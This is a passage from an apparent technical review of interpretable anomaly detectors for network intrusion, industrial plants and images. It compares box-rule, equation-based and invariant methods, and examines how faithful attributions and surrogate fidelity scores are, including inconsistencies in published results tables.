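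1. **Reconstruction.** The decoder receives a random point from inside the box and has to rebuild the original connection from it. This ties the box to the connection that produced it.
2. **Distribution.** The loss −Σ log(uⱼ − lⱼ) penalises narrow limits. A width of 0.1 costs 2.30 and a width of 0.5 costs 0.69, so boxes do not shrink to single training examples.
3. **Density.** The loss is the box's volume divided by the number of normal connections inside it. A box of volume 0.02 with 20 connections costs 0.001. Doubling its volume to gain only five more would raise the cost to 0.0016.
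4. **Interval.** Penalties on the total width, and on limits far from the connection, keep the numbers stable during training.
5. **Entropy.** This spreads the gaps between the connection and its limits over many features, so that a few features do not get all of the slack.

The distribution and density objectives work against each other, and the balance between them matters most. Removing the density objective cut the F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 by 27.5 percentage points. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and 100% is perfect.) Removing the entropy objective cut it by 9.5 points. The paper's explanation is that the gaps became nearly uniform across features, but this seems backwards because the formula rewards uniform gaps.

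### From boxes to Suricata rules

Every normal connection in the training data produces its own box, about two million in total for CIC-IDS2017. Many overlap, and IDSForge merges them without changing the region they cover. For example, if two boxes differ only in the mean lengths they accept, 400 to 600 for one and 500 to 800 for the other, IDSForge replaces them with a single box that accepts 400 to 800.

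Merging the boxes is harder with eight features, so Fu and colleagues borrow a method from chip design. They turn every limit into a yes-or-no question, such as "is the mean length at least 400?", and every box into a combination of answers. A program called Espresso then looks for a shorter list of combinations that accepts the same inputs. It may not find the shortest list, but Fu and colleagues prove that the region stays the same, except for points exactly on a boundary.

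The merged boxes run as rules in Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection engine. Each box becomes a "pass" rule, and a default rule raises an alarm for everything else sent to that server. Once the rules are loaded, they make the decisions without the neural network, so they are faithful to the detector by definition, which answers Rudin's complaint about fidelity.

IDSForge scored an F1 of at least 98.79% on all six public datasets that Fu and colleagues tried. ContraMTD, the strongest of the seven rival detectors trained without attack labels, scored between 92.19% and 94.82%. The rules handled 7.8 gigabits per second in Suricata and added a median of 3.1 microseconds per packet. F1 was 0.7 to 2.1 points lower there because Suricata has to compute the features as packets arrive.

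When normal traffic changes, operators mark false alarms, and IDSForge retrains once the false positive rate for a server passes 1%. Retraining doesn't need the old traffic, because the decoder can generate similar connections from the existing rules. Fu and colleagues prove that an update never rejects a connection that the rules previously accepted. This also means that if an operator wrongly marks an attack as a false alarm, later updates won't correct the mistake, and somebody has to find the rule that accepts the attack and tighten or delete it.

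### Choosing the nearest rule

An input raises an alarm because it fails every rule for its server. Listing thousands of failures would be useless, so IDSForge reports only the nearest rule and which of its limits the input breaks. The distance to a rule is the largest amount by which any one feature falls outside its limits, as a share of that feature's range.

The stuck sensor shows a problem with this measure. Suppose the machine ran at loads from 0 to 12, and six boxes cover that range, each spanning 2 units. The table shows the three boxes nearest to the stuck reading (3, 4.8, 3.6), with distances as shares of each sensor's range.

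| Loads covered | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Largest distance | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 4.8 to 6.4 | 2.88 to 3.84 | 2.16 to 2.88 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 4 to 6 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.92 to 2.88 | 1.44 to 2.16 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 8 to 10 | 6.4 to 8 | 3.84 to 4.8 | 2.88 to 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

IDSForge would pick the box for loads 6 to 8 and report that all three sensors are outside their limits. The box for loads 8 to 10 would have identified sensor 1 alone. IDSForge compares boxes only by the largest distance, so it does not penalize moving two extra sensors. Adding up the distances instead would pick the better box.

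Fu and colleagues use the largest distance because it gives an exact guarantee about evasion. Changing every sensor by less than 0.19 of the range could not clear this alarm. This helps in judging how easily an attacker could evade detection, but finding what broke is a different question. A tool could use one distance for the guarantee and another for the explanation.

### Reading 15,850 rules

IDSForge's rule set for CIC-IDS2017 has 15,850 rules, which would take about 264 hours to read at a minute each. The surrogates that Zhang and colleagues extracted had between 13 and 23 rules. Rudin suggests limiting the size of readable models because people can handle only about five to nine things at once. By that standard, IDSForge is not a readable model.

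As with extracted rules, an operator with an alarm has little to read. IDSForge shows one rule with at most eight features, which the operator can check against the connection in a few seconds. The operator still has to trust that no other rule accepts the connection, but a computer can confirm that exactly.

A reviewer has far more to read, but could take one server at a time, because IDSForge keeps separate rules for each. The reviewer could also search the rules, for instance for any that would accept a connection with a million packets, and find every match. In practice the rules are more searchable than readable, but that is still an advantage over a neural network, where a reviewer can usually only try examples.

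A search might well find some surprisingly permissive rules. As Fu and colleagues added more days of training data, the average normalised volume of a rule grew from 0.12 to 0.68. If that figure is the share of the feature space a rule covers, an average rule accepts about two-thirds of all possible combinations of values for the features it limits. That is hard to reconcile with a tight boundary around normal traffic, and the paper does not discuss it.

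### One equation per sensor

A physical plant allows for much shorter models, because its readings obey physical laws. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present GeCo, which learns one equation for each sensor and actuator from records of normal operation. For the level of a water tank in SWaT, it found this equation:

next level = 1.0 × current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

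An engineer can check this at a glance. The level doesn't change without flow, inflow raises it, and outflow lowers it by nearly the same amount. The small constant at the end is probably noise.

GeCo finds such equations by trying every combination of up to three inputs, either added or multiplied. It fits each candidate's coefficients to the data and keeps the equation with the lowest squared error. For the 48 variables in SWaT, it tests 1.77 million candidates. Engineers can also add their own equation forms. When Wolsing and colleagues added the formula for mixing hot and cold water, GeCo identified the right inputs for the temperature of a tank in another dataset.

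A single prediction error is often just noise, so GeCo accumulates errors over time:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |xₜ − x̂ₜ| − δ)

Here xₜ is the actual value, x̂ₜ is the predicted value, and δ is an allowance slightly above the usual error. The alarm goes off when C passes a threshold based on its highest value in training. Suppose the level sensor sticks while the inflow is 2 and the outflow is zero. The equation predicts a rise of 0.393 at every step, but the reading stays the same, so C grows by 0.393 − δ each time. The alarm comes from the level equation, so the operator knows to doubt the level reading and compare it with the inflow and outflow.

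If inflow and outflow are both 2, the predicted change is almost zero and the stuck sensor raises no alarm. The missed alarm does little harm because the true level isn't changing either.

### Mined invariants

An older approach is to find invariants, statements that always hold during normal operation. *SoK* (2023), a review of intrusion detection for industry, gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve is open only when the water is below its maximum level. A program can find such invariants by itself, given enough normal data. Any violation raises an alarm, and the violated invariant explains it. The box rule that detected the stuck sensor, with sensor 1 above 6.67 whenever sensor 2 is above 4, is such an invariant.

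Feng et al. (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Invariant Rule Mining*, generate invariants for general data using decision trees and association rules, which record conditions that occur together. They report that their method detects anomalies about as well as popular detectors.

However, one wrong invariant is enough to cause false alarms. Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with an invariant miner and a neural next-step predictor. The table gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the number of false alarms.

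| Dataset | GeCo | Mined invariants | Neural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 86.1%, 4 | 86.1%, 182 | 75.0%, 36 |
| WADI | 78.6%, 0 | 42.9%, 2 | 64.3%, 7 |
| HAI | 90.0%, 8 | 50.0%, 12 | 26.0%, 14 |
| BATADAL | 100%, 0 | 100%, 865 | 14.3%, 1 |

People write bad invariants too. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 invariants that experts had written for SWaT and dropped 16 because they caused too many false alarms. After removing duplicates, they had 33, which caught 52.8% of the attacks with three false alarms.

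These comparisons may overstate GeCo's advantage. The competing detectors were reimplementations, and the invariant miner's original publication reported detecting every attack in WADI, compared with 42.9% for the reimplementation. Wolsing and colleagues also chose GeCo's alarm settings separately for each dataset. They recommend starting with a threshold of about 1.5 times the highest training value, but used 8.02 for HAI. However, GeCo with default settings detected all five attacks on a simulated chemical process without a false alarm.

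GeCo's practical limit is training time. Training took 15 hours for SWaT and nearly 47 days for WADI, which has 122 variables, on a machine running 128 processes in parallel. Restricting the search to neighbouring parts of the plant would shorten training but could miss unexpected connections.

### Scores that split into local parts

No one can write an equation or a sensible box for each pixel of a photograph. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) presents a more modest alternative called FCDD (fully convolutional data description). FCDD is still a deep network, but its score is a sum of terms that each depend on a small patch of the image.

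An ordinary one-class network mixes information from the whole image before measuring the distance from the centre. FCDD uses only convolutional and pooling layers, which preserve the layout of the image, so its output is a coarse grid. The anomaly score is the sum of the grid's values, which are all positive. A value can be high only because of something in its own patch of the image.

An autoencoder's score is also a sum, but every term depends on every input, which is why healthy sensor 2 had the largest error. If the score instead had three terms, each measuring how far one pair of sensors is from its normal proportions, the terms would be 6.62 for sensors 1 and 2, 4.21 for sensors 1 and 3, and 0 for sensors 2 and 3. Both large terms involve sensor 1, the faulty one. Each term must still cover enough sensors, however, because a term that depended on sensor 1 alone would miss the fault.

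FCDD produces a full-size heatmap by spreading each grid value over its patch with a fixed bell-shaped weighting. The grid values are exact parts of the score, but the way they are spread within each patch is an approximation. How the network computes a value from its patch is as opaque as in any other deep network. A bright spot on a picture of a machine part shows where the anomaly is, but not whether the network responded to a scratch or a shadow, so Rudin's objection to saliency maps still applies.

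Liznerski and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, FCDD had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.96 for a similar network without the restriction. On ImageNet the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.97, so FCDD ranked a normal image above an anomaly about twice as often.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* claimed the best results so far at marking the defective pixels in MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufacturing defects, with an average AUC of 0.92. Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, reran the experiments and got within two percentage points of every published score. But they also ranked the methods on each of the 15 object types, tested the differences statistically, and concluded that the claim to beat all earlier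 methods should be treated with care.

Some detectors are called interpretable on weaker grounds. In the 2026 maximum-margin detector by Yang and colleagues, the weights of the last layer give the centre and radius of the sphere that encloses normal data. These show how far outside the sphere an input lies, but the sphere, like Deep SVDD's, is in an internal space that people can't read. Knowing that the stuck reading lies 3 units from the centre of a sphere with a radius of 2 would not help an engineer find the broken sensor. Yang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, to show which parts of an image matter.

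Their detector beat its strongest rival on CIFAR-10 by 9.6 percentage points of AUC. But it trained on a tenth of the abnormal images, while most of the rivals trained on none, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much detection performance is lost by making a detector interpretable.

### Whether readable detectors cost accuracy

FCDD lost some accuracy, as one would expect with images. On network traffic and plant sensor data, IDSForge and GeCo both beat neural detectors, which fits Rudin's claim about structured data. IDSForge's result is the more striking, but there are several reasons to think its lead would shrink in practice.

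It uses separate rules for each server, and the paper attributes the weak results of rivals such as Kitsune to their single threshold for all traffic. A mail server and a web server behave differently, so separate models would probably help any detector. Fu and colleagues did not test an ordinary autoencoder with a separate threshold for each server, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the boxes.

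Labelled attacks may also have been used to choose the settings. Fu and colleagues tried 256 random combinations of weights for the five objectives on CIC-IDS2017. F1 ranged from 86.1% to 98.9%, with a median of 94.2%, whereas the default weights gave 99.65%. ContraMTD scored 94.1% on the same data, about the same as IDSForge with typical untuned weights. An operator with no recorded attacks cannot use F1 to tune the weights. But if the default weights also produced the high scores on the other five datasets, they may transfer well enough that operators do not need to tune them.

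The test data also made detection easier for IDSForge. Fu and colleagues split each dataset at random, so most test connections closely resembled some in the training data. When they trained only on Monday's traffic in CIC-IDS2017, F1 was still good, at 97.55%. In a separate comparison using labelled data, a decision tree with the same eight features reached 99.4%, while a transformer, a much larger kind of neural network, reached 96.3%. Like the extracted rules, this result suggests that simple limits on a few features are enough to separate most of these simulated attacks from normal traffic.

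Half of the test connections were attacks, which also makes F1 higher than it would be on a real network. IDSForge passed 99.66% of normal traffic on CIC-IDS2017. On a network with a million normal connections and 100 attacks a day, that rate would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day, and only about 3% of all alarms would be real.

Fu and colleagues have not yet run IDSForge on large-scale production traffic, and they leave attackers who study the rules to future work. Such attackers are a greater concern for a readable detector than for an opaque one, because anyone with a copy of the rules would know exactly which connections get through.

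## Do explanations match what the detector computes?

Attributions, references and surrogates can misdescribe the detector, unlike IDSForge's rules, which make the decisions themselves. Checking these explanations is hard because nobody knows in advance which features drove a deep network's score, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the score changes, check whether the explanation changes when they rerun it or scramble the network's weights, or count how often a surrogate's decision matches the detector's.

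### Six methods and six lists

The choice of attribution method matters because different methods can produce different lists of features. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six methods on four systems: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one, VulDeePecker, that finds flaws in source code. They counted how many of the ten top-ranked features each pair of methods shared. On VulDeePecker, every method picked a different set of ten.

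In one program with a buffer overflow, integrated gradients highlighted a command that fills a block of memory. LIME highlighted a later command that copies memory and counted the first command as evidence against a flaw.

All four systems are classifiers trained with labels, but attributions for anomaly detectors disagree too. For the stuck sensor, raw errors and Shapley values with the load-10 baseline rank different sensors first. Both are calculated correctly, so disagreement alone does not show which method is unfaithful. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that share an unsuitable baseline will tend to agree.

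### Replacing the top features

Warnecke and colleagues propose six criteria for evaluating explanations in security, of which descriptive accuracy is the closest to faithfulness. They set the k most relevant features to zero, run the classifier again and record its remaining score for the original class. If the explanation found the right features, the score should drop quickly as k grows. The table gives the area under the curve of score against k, so lower is better. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

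| System | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, app features | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Malicious PDFs | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| Malware, bytecode | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| Flaws in code | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

An explanation could pass this test by marking everything as relevant, so Warnecke and colleagues also measure sparsity. For one malicious app, LRP scored 14 features above 0.2 on a relevance scale from −1 to 1, while LEMNA scored 2,048 features above 0.2. Their other criteria are that a method should work on every input, give the same result each time, run fast enough and resist tampering. SHAP returned zero for every feature of one harmless app, so it did not work on every input. LEMNA needed about an hour for the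 largest app.

Setting a feature to zero makes some sense for an Android app, since an app without a particular permission is still an ordinary app. It makes less sense for a pressure sensor in a running plant, where the training data contain no zero readings. Such unfamiliar inputs cause more trouble for an anomaly detector than for a classifier, because the detector is designed to give them high scores. Setting the sensor's value to zero can therefore create a new anomaly while removing the old one.

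The stuck-sensor example shows how much an explanation depends on the replacement value. The flagged reading (3, 4.8, 3.6) scores 9, and the table gives the score after replacing one sensor's reading and keeping the other two.

| Replacement value | Sensor 1 replaced | Sensor 2 replaced | Sensor 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23.04 | 8.30 | 9.91 |
| Average reading, for an average load of 5 | 5.76 | 4.22 | 6.64 |
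| The autoencoder's rebuilt value | 3.69 | 4.46 | 6.66 |
| Correct reading at load 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Replacing the broken sensor's reading with zero more than doubles the score, because no healthy machine shows (0, 4.8, 3.6). An explanation that named sensor 1 would fail the test, and one that named sensor 2 would barely pass. Using the average reading also favours sensor 2, while using the rebuilt value or the correct reading favours sensor 1. All twelve scores are correct outputs of the same detector, so a test result means little unless the study states what replaced the removed features.

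A replacement can also lower the score for a bad reason, by landing in one of the blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found.

### The steel mill

A related test replaces random groups of features instead of the top ones. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, simulated a mill that rolls steel strip thinner in four stages. They generated 20,000 records of 42 variables, made 3% of the records anomalous, and trained eight detectors. For each explained anomaly, they replaced 20 of the variables with baseline values 100 times, using a different group each time. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the fall in the anomaly score and the summed attributions of the replaced variables.

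SHAP had the highest faithfulness on all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors and poorly on autoencoders. Counterfactuals came last, except on autoencoders, where they beat LIME.

SHAP ranked first here but last on three of the four security systems. One likely reason is that SHAP can sample the combinations of 42 variables much better than those of the thousands of features in an Android app. The test also suits SHAP, which builds its attributions from the effects of replacing groups of features with baseline values. The counterfactuals were at a disadvantage because Jakubowski and colleagues had to turn them into attributions using the size of each change, and a large change to one variable may affect the score less than a small change to another.

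Replacing half of the variables at once can also produce records that violate the rolling equations. The simulated mill makes 20 products, and a mixed record could combine the thickness of one with the rolling forces of another. Jakubowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the baseline values and on how many features they replace.

### Reruns, small changes and random weights

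LIME, LEMNA and kernel SHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues ran LEMNA twice on one PDF file, and some of the most relevant features in the first run had very little relevance in the second. At least one of the two explanations must describe the classifier poorly. Gradient methods avoid this problem because they perform the same calculation each time.

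A stricter test changes the input slightly. Jakubowski and colleagues divide the change in the attributions by the change in the input and take the largest ratio among ten nearby points. These points are artificial, because anomalies have few real data points near them. If the input changes by 0.1 and the attributions by 0.5, the ratio is 5, and a lower ratio means a more stable explanation. SHAP was the most stable method for most detectors.

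Stability is no evidence that an explanation is right, since a constant answer is always stable. In the 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, the distilled tree that passed nearly everything in TON-IoT scored 1.00 for robustness to small changes but 0.08 for fidelity. And if a detector's boundary bends sharply near the flagged input, a faithful explanation should change when the input does.

Another test replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the detector learned. For instance, a heatmap that traces the edges in an image can look convincing with any weights. None of the anomaly detection studies in this section ran this test, although it needs no labels or replacement values.

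However, the test can mislead on a single alarm. Suppose randomising the weights in the stuck-sensor example produces a network whose outputs are all close to zero. The squared errors are then about 9, 23.04 and 12.96, so sensor 2 still ranks first, although the raw errors of the trained detector are the exact terms of its score. The test therefore needs many alarms and several sets of random weights. Even then, passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights, so an attribution with an unsuitable baseline would still pass.

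### Listening to a wood planer

One way to avoid unrealistic replacements is to use ones supplied by the detector. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) does this with sound from an industrial wood planer. The researchers turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each pitch is over time. They trained on 4,327 normal recordings and tested on 3,235 others, of which 105 contained a broken, stuck or uneven board.

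The study compared two ways of training the same network. The standard autoencoder rebuilds the whole spectrogram. The masked autoencoder receives a spectrogram with 30% hidden in small patches and has to fill in the hidden parts using the surrounding sound. Over five training runs, the standard version had an average AUC of 0.885 and the masked version 0.864, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

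For each version they computed six attributions: the error map (the squared error at every point), saliency maps, SmoothGrad (saliency averaged over noisy copies), integrated gradients, GradSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) and Grad-CAM. They then replaced the highlighted moments of the recording with the network's own reconstruction and ran the network again:

faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement) / (error before), with negative values set to 0

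If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the score is 0.6. The masked autoencoder's explanations scored higher for all six methods and at every cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Its error map did best when only the top 2% to 5% counted.

The error map had an advantage because it ranks moments by their reconstruction error, and replacing a moment with its reconstruction mostly removes that error. In the stuck-sensor example, replacing one reading with its reconstructed value lowers the score by 1.64, 1.23 or 1.13 times that sensor's squared error, depending on the sensor. The faithfulness scores would be 0.59, 0.50 and 0.26 for sensors 1, 2 and 3. These scores are closely related to the raw errors, although the two can rank the sensors differently, as they do here.

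The masked autoencoder may score higher than the other network because its errors are concentrated in fewer moments, so replacing a few moments removes more of its total error. Its higher scores would then mean that it is easier to explain briefly, which is useful, but not that the attributions describe it more accurately.

Elrashid and colleagues also did not replace randomly chosen moments for comparison. If the error were spread evenly over ten seconds, replacing any one second would score about 0.1.

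People marked the audible faults in 46 of the anomalous recordings, and one version of the test replaces a highlighted second only if it overlaps such a mark. An attribution that correctly showed the network reacting to background noise would therefore get no credit. The other version replaces individual highlighted frames wherever they are, so it is the better test of faithfulness. Elrashid and colleagues separately measured how well the attributions matched the human marks. The best F-score was 0.63, for the masked autoencoder's saliency map, compared with 0.55 for the standard autoencoder's error map.

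### When the explanation includes everything

*Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) reverses the replacement test by keeping the top features and removing the rest. The detector, AddGraph, flags unusual links in a network that changes over time. The data are messages between 1,899 students, with artificial anomalies added. An explanation names up to five people and counts as faithful if the part of the network around them is enough to reproduce the score.

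The new method and a simple gradient method both scored 1.001 for the links that the detector flagged most confidently, where 1 means that the method reproduced the detector's score exactly. They also had identical scores for the other groups of links, which is unsurprising because they use the same formula for this part of the explanation. A person in this data has on average fewer than two links at a time, so five people often cover the whole neighbourhood. The explanations for the confident alarms left nothing out, which is the problem that Warnecke and colleagues' sparsity criterion addresses.

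A second measurement is more informative because it includes a random baseline. AddGraph keeps a memory of earlier snapshots of the network, and Nekka and colleagues' method is meant to identify the one that influenced the score most. Altering that snapshot had an average effect of 0.127, compared with 0.074 for a randomly chosen one. The comparison covers only ten links from each of four groups, with two random seeds. A baseline that always chose the most recent snapshot would have been a stricter test, since the method chose that snapshot in two of the three worked examples.

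### Fidelity depends on the class mix

For surrogates, the usual test is fidelity. It requires no replacement values, so it looks like the most solid measure available. But it is an average over two kinds of input:

fidelity = a × (agreement on attacks) + (1 − a) × (agreement on normal inputs)

A surrogate's fidelity, its overall rate of agreement with the detector, depends on the share of attacks in the test set. If a surrogate agrees with the detector on 60% of attacks and 99% of normal traffic, its fidelity is 91.2% when attacks make up a fifth of the test set and 67.8% when they make up four-fifths.

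A rule set that flags nothing agrees with the detector only on the inputs the detector passes, so its agreement score equals the share of inputs passed. In two of the Ano2Rule tests by Li and colleagues, the 2019 box method produced rules that flagged nothing. These rules were equally useless in both tests, but they scored 0.07 in one and 0.889 in the other.

### One surrogate, two fidelities

Li and colleagues (2023) and Fu and colleagues, in the IDSForge paper, turned LIME into a surrogate for an autoencoder and tested it on CIC-IDS2017. Both groups report that the surrogate caught 78.89% of attacks and let through 0.14% of normal traffic, but the fidelity is 69.18% in the 2023 paper and 15.89% in the IDSForge paper.

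With 20% attacks, the surrogate's accuracy against the true labels is 0.2 × 78.89 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 15.89, which is the lower figure. Fu and colleagues, however, define fidelity as agreement with the detector and explicitly distinguish it from accuracy. The same calculation gives 69.18% if about 88% of the test inputs are attacks, so a different class mix could explain the gap. But other rows of the 2023 table do not fit that mix, so its fidelity scores are not simply accuracy.

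If a fidelity score is really accuracy, the three printed numbers determine the share of attacks, a = (fidelity − true negative rate) / (true positive rate − true negative rate). The table shows this share for every surrogate in the IDSForge comparison. SCD-Tree is the rule extractor by Zhang and colleagues.

| Surrogate | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
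| LEMNA | 20.0% | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| Trustee | 20.0% | 17.0% | 96.7% |
| SCD-Tree | 19.9% | 17.0% | 95.0% |

For CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, all the rows agree, and the shares match those in the released data (19.8% and 16.9%). Agreement with the detector would produce this result if the autoencoder made no mistakes on the test set, or if its mistakes cancelled out in all eight rows. Neither is likely. The autoencoder that Zhang and colleagues explained on CIC-IDS data was right 94.4% of the time.

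The TON-IoT rows cannot all be correct for one test set, whatever the autoencoder's outputs were. SCD-Tree differs from the detector on 7.17% of inputs and LIME agrees with it on 13.42%, so SCD-Tree and LIME can agree with each other on at most 20.59% of inputs. But their true positive rates are 92.50% and 79.39%, so at least 71.89% of attacks are flagged by both. Attacks can therefore make up at most 29% of the test set. The same reasoning applied to Trustee and normal traffic shows that attacks must make up at least 45%.

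Some of the rates also look misplaced. For Trustee on CIC-IDS2017, Fu and colleagues give a true positive rate of 99.81% and a true negative rate of 38.44%, but Li and colleagues' 2023 table has these two numbers swapped. SCD-Tree's rates of 99.37% and 93.60% are also swapped compared with those Zhang and colleagues published. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Trustee's true positive rate equals its true negative rate from 2023, and its true negative rate equals its fidelity from 2023. The tables do not show what caused these discrepancies.

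When attacks make up 20% of the data, swapping the two rates back raises Trustee's accuracy from 50.7% to 87.5% and SCD-Tree's from 94.8% to 98.2%.

### Do surrogates disagree on 5 to 7% of inputs?

Fu and colleagues conclude that even SCD-Tree, the best surrogate they tested, disagrees with the detector on 5.25% to 7.17% of connections. The figures for CIC-IDS2017 (5.25%) and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (6.99%) match SCD-Tree's error rates against the labels. The 7.17% comes from the TON-IoT rows that contradict each other.

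The error rates of a surrogate and a detector only limit how often the two can disagree. Suppose the surrogate is wrong on 5.25% of inputs and the detector on 5.62%, the error rate of Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder. They could disagree on anywhere from 0.37% of inputs, if the detector makes all of the surrogate's mistakes, to 10.87%, if they share none.

The claim may still be about right. Zhang and colleagues reported a fidelity of 94.31% for SCD-Tree on CIC-IDS data. The resulting disagreement of 5.69% is compatible with the other rates in its row. But the IDSForge comparison is not good evidence for the claim. IDSForge's fidelity of 100% is unaffected, because it follows from the design.

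The older tables also have problems. In the 2023 results for the one-class support vector machine on CIC-IDS2017, both Trustee and Li and colleagues' method catch 100% of attacks and pass 100% of normal traffic. Two surrogates with perfect rates classify every input the same way, so they must have the same fidelity, but the table lists 0.539 for Trustee and 0.9275 for Li and colleagues' method.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a variational autoencoder, the reported fidelity equals the true positive rate in 13 of the 20 rows for competing methods. In one of those rows, Trustee classifies 99.95% of normal web pages as normal but detects no malicious ones. About 98% of the pages in that dataset are normal and the detector was 99.75% accurate, so Trustee and the detector should agree on roughly 98% of pages, but the reported fidelity is 0.

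LIME's results also changed between the two papers, which share several authors. As a surrogate for an autoencoder on CIC-IDS data, LIME passed 0.14% of normal traffic in the 2023 paper and 97.86% in the 2024 paper. These papers' fidelity rankings of surrogates therefore deserve little weight until someone recomputes them from the individual verdicts.

### Measurements that would settle it

Authors could prevent most of this confusion by publishing counts instead of one percentage. For attacks and normal inputs separately, they could report how many inputs both models flag, neither flags, only the detector flags and only the surrogate flags. Readers could then calculate fidelity for any class mix and see whether a score measured agreement with the detector or with the labels.

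Agreement between the surrogate and the detector should be reported separately for inputs near the threshold. Most test inputs are clearly normal or clearly anomalous, and almost any surrogate matches the detector on those. If 100 of 10,000 inputs score close to the threshold, and the surrogate disagrees with the detector on half of those and no others, its fidelity is 99.5% even though it does no better than chance near the threshold. In the stuck-sensor example, where the threshold is 4, one could report agreement for readings that score between 3 and 5.

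It would also help to sort the inputs by the detector's verdicts. This requires no labels, so a plant or a security team could do it with last month's data. The important number is the share of the detector's alarms that the surrogate also raises. If a detector flags one normal input in 2,000, a surrogate that never raised an alarm would have 99.95% fidelity on normal data but would explain none of the alarms.

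## Do the named features locate the cause?

A faithful attribution can still name the wrong component if the fault spread before the alarm. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on the SWaT water plant. One, on the sensor AIT202, did not affect the rest of the plant, and the detector named AIT202 at once. The other, on the pressure sensor DPIT301, disturbed pumps in a distant stage of the process. The alarm came several minutes later (the paper gives both seven and fourteen), and by then other devices had the largest errors. A flow meter in that stage, which was only reacting to the attack, set off the alarm.

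The cause can also be missing from the list because no sensor measures it. A plant records flows, temperatures and valve positions but often not the condition of a pump, so an attribution can at best identify a nearby symptom of a pump fault.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods for mostly identifying where an anomaly began and not how it came about. In a measurement anomaly the reading is wrong, and in a mechanistic one the process itself has changed. The stuck sensor in the running example is a measurement anomaly, since the machine is working normally. An engineer who sees only "sensor 1" still has to find out whether to replace the sensor or repair the machine.

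### Tests on 156 manipulations

To check whether attributions find the cause, someone has to know the cause. For SWaT and WADI, the two Singapore water systems, the operators attacked their own plants and recorded which parts they changed and when. Fung and colleagues used 47 of these attacks. Some changed several parts at once, which gave 67 separate manipulations. They added 89 more from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant, by changing one sensor or actuator at a time by two to five standard deviations. (They ran 100 simulations, but 11 made the plant shut down.)

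The study tested five detectors. AR and PASAD are statistical methods that model each feature separately. The other three are deep next-step predictors: a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM). The eight attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, three refinements of saliency maps, and a method that replaces one feature at a time with its average value.

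Several results gave good reason to expect that the named features would locate the cause. Kravchik and Shabtai had reported that the few largest errors located eight of ten SWaT attacks, and Hwang and Lee had located both attacks they tried. Fung and colleagues began with an artificial test in which one altered input feature was the only source of error. With the CNN on SWaT, raw error ranked that feature about 16th on average, while saliency maps and SHAP ranked it between second and third.

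The results on the manipulations were much worse. The table shows how often the manipulated part had one of the largest raw errors when the alarm went off.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In top 5 | In top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
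| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

The two statistical detectors probably did worst because they ignore the relations between features. When a healthy pump responds to a false reading, they treat its response as a new anomaly.

Average rank is the manipulated part's place in the list divided by the number of features, averaged over all manipulations. Fung and colleagues describe it as the share of the list an operator searches before reaching the right part. An average rank of 0.187 is about tenth place among SWaT's 51 features, and a random order would give about 0.51.

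The average rank can hide large differences in usefulness. With 51 features, a method that ranks the right part first in four cases out of five and last in the fifth scores 0.216, the same as a method that always ranks it eleventh. Most engineers would surely prefer the first method. The GRU has the best average rank in the table, but the CNN's top feature is right more often.

### Alarms that come too early

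Fung and colleagues compared three attribution methods (saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA) with raw error on each of the three deep detectors. At the moment of the alarm, raw error did better in all nine comparisons. For the CNN, its average rank was 0.187, against 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps.

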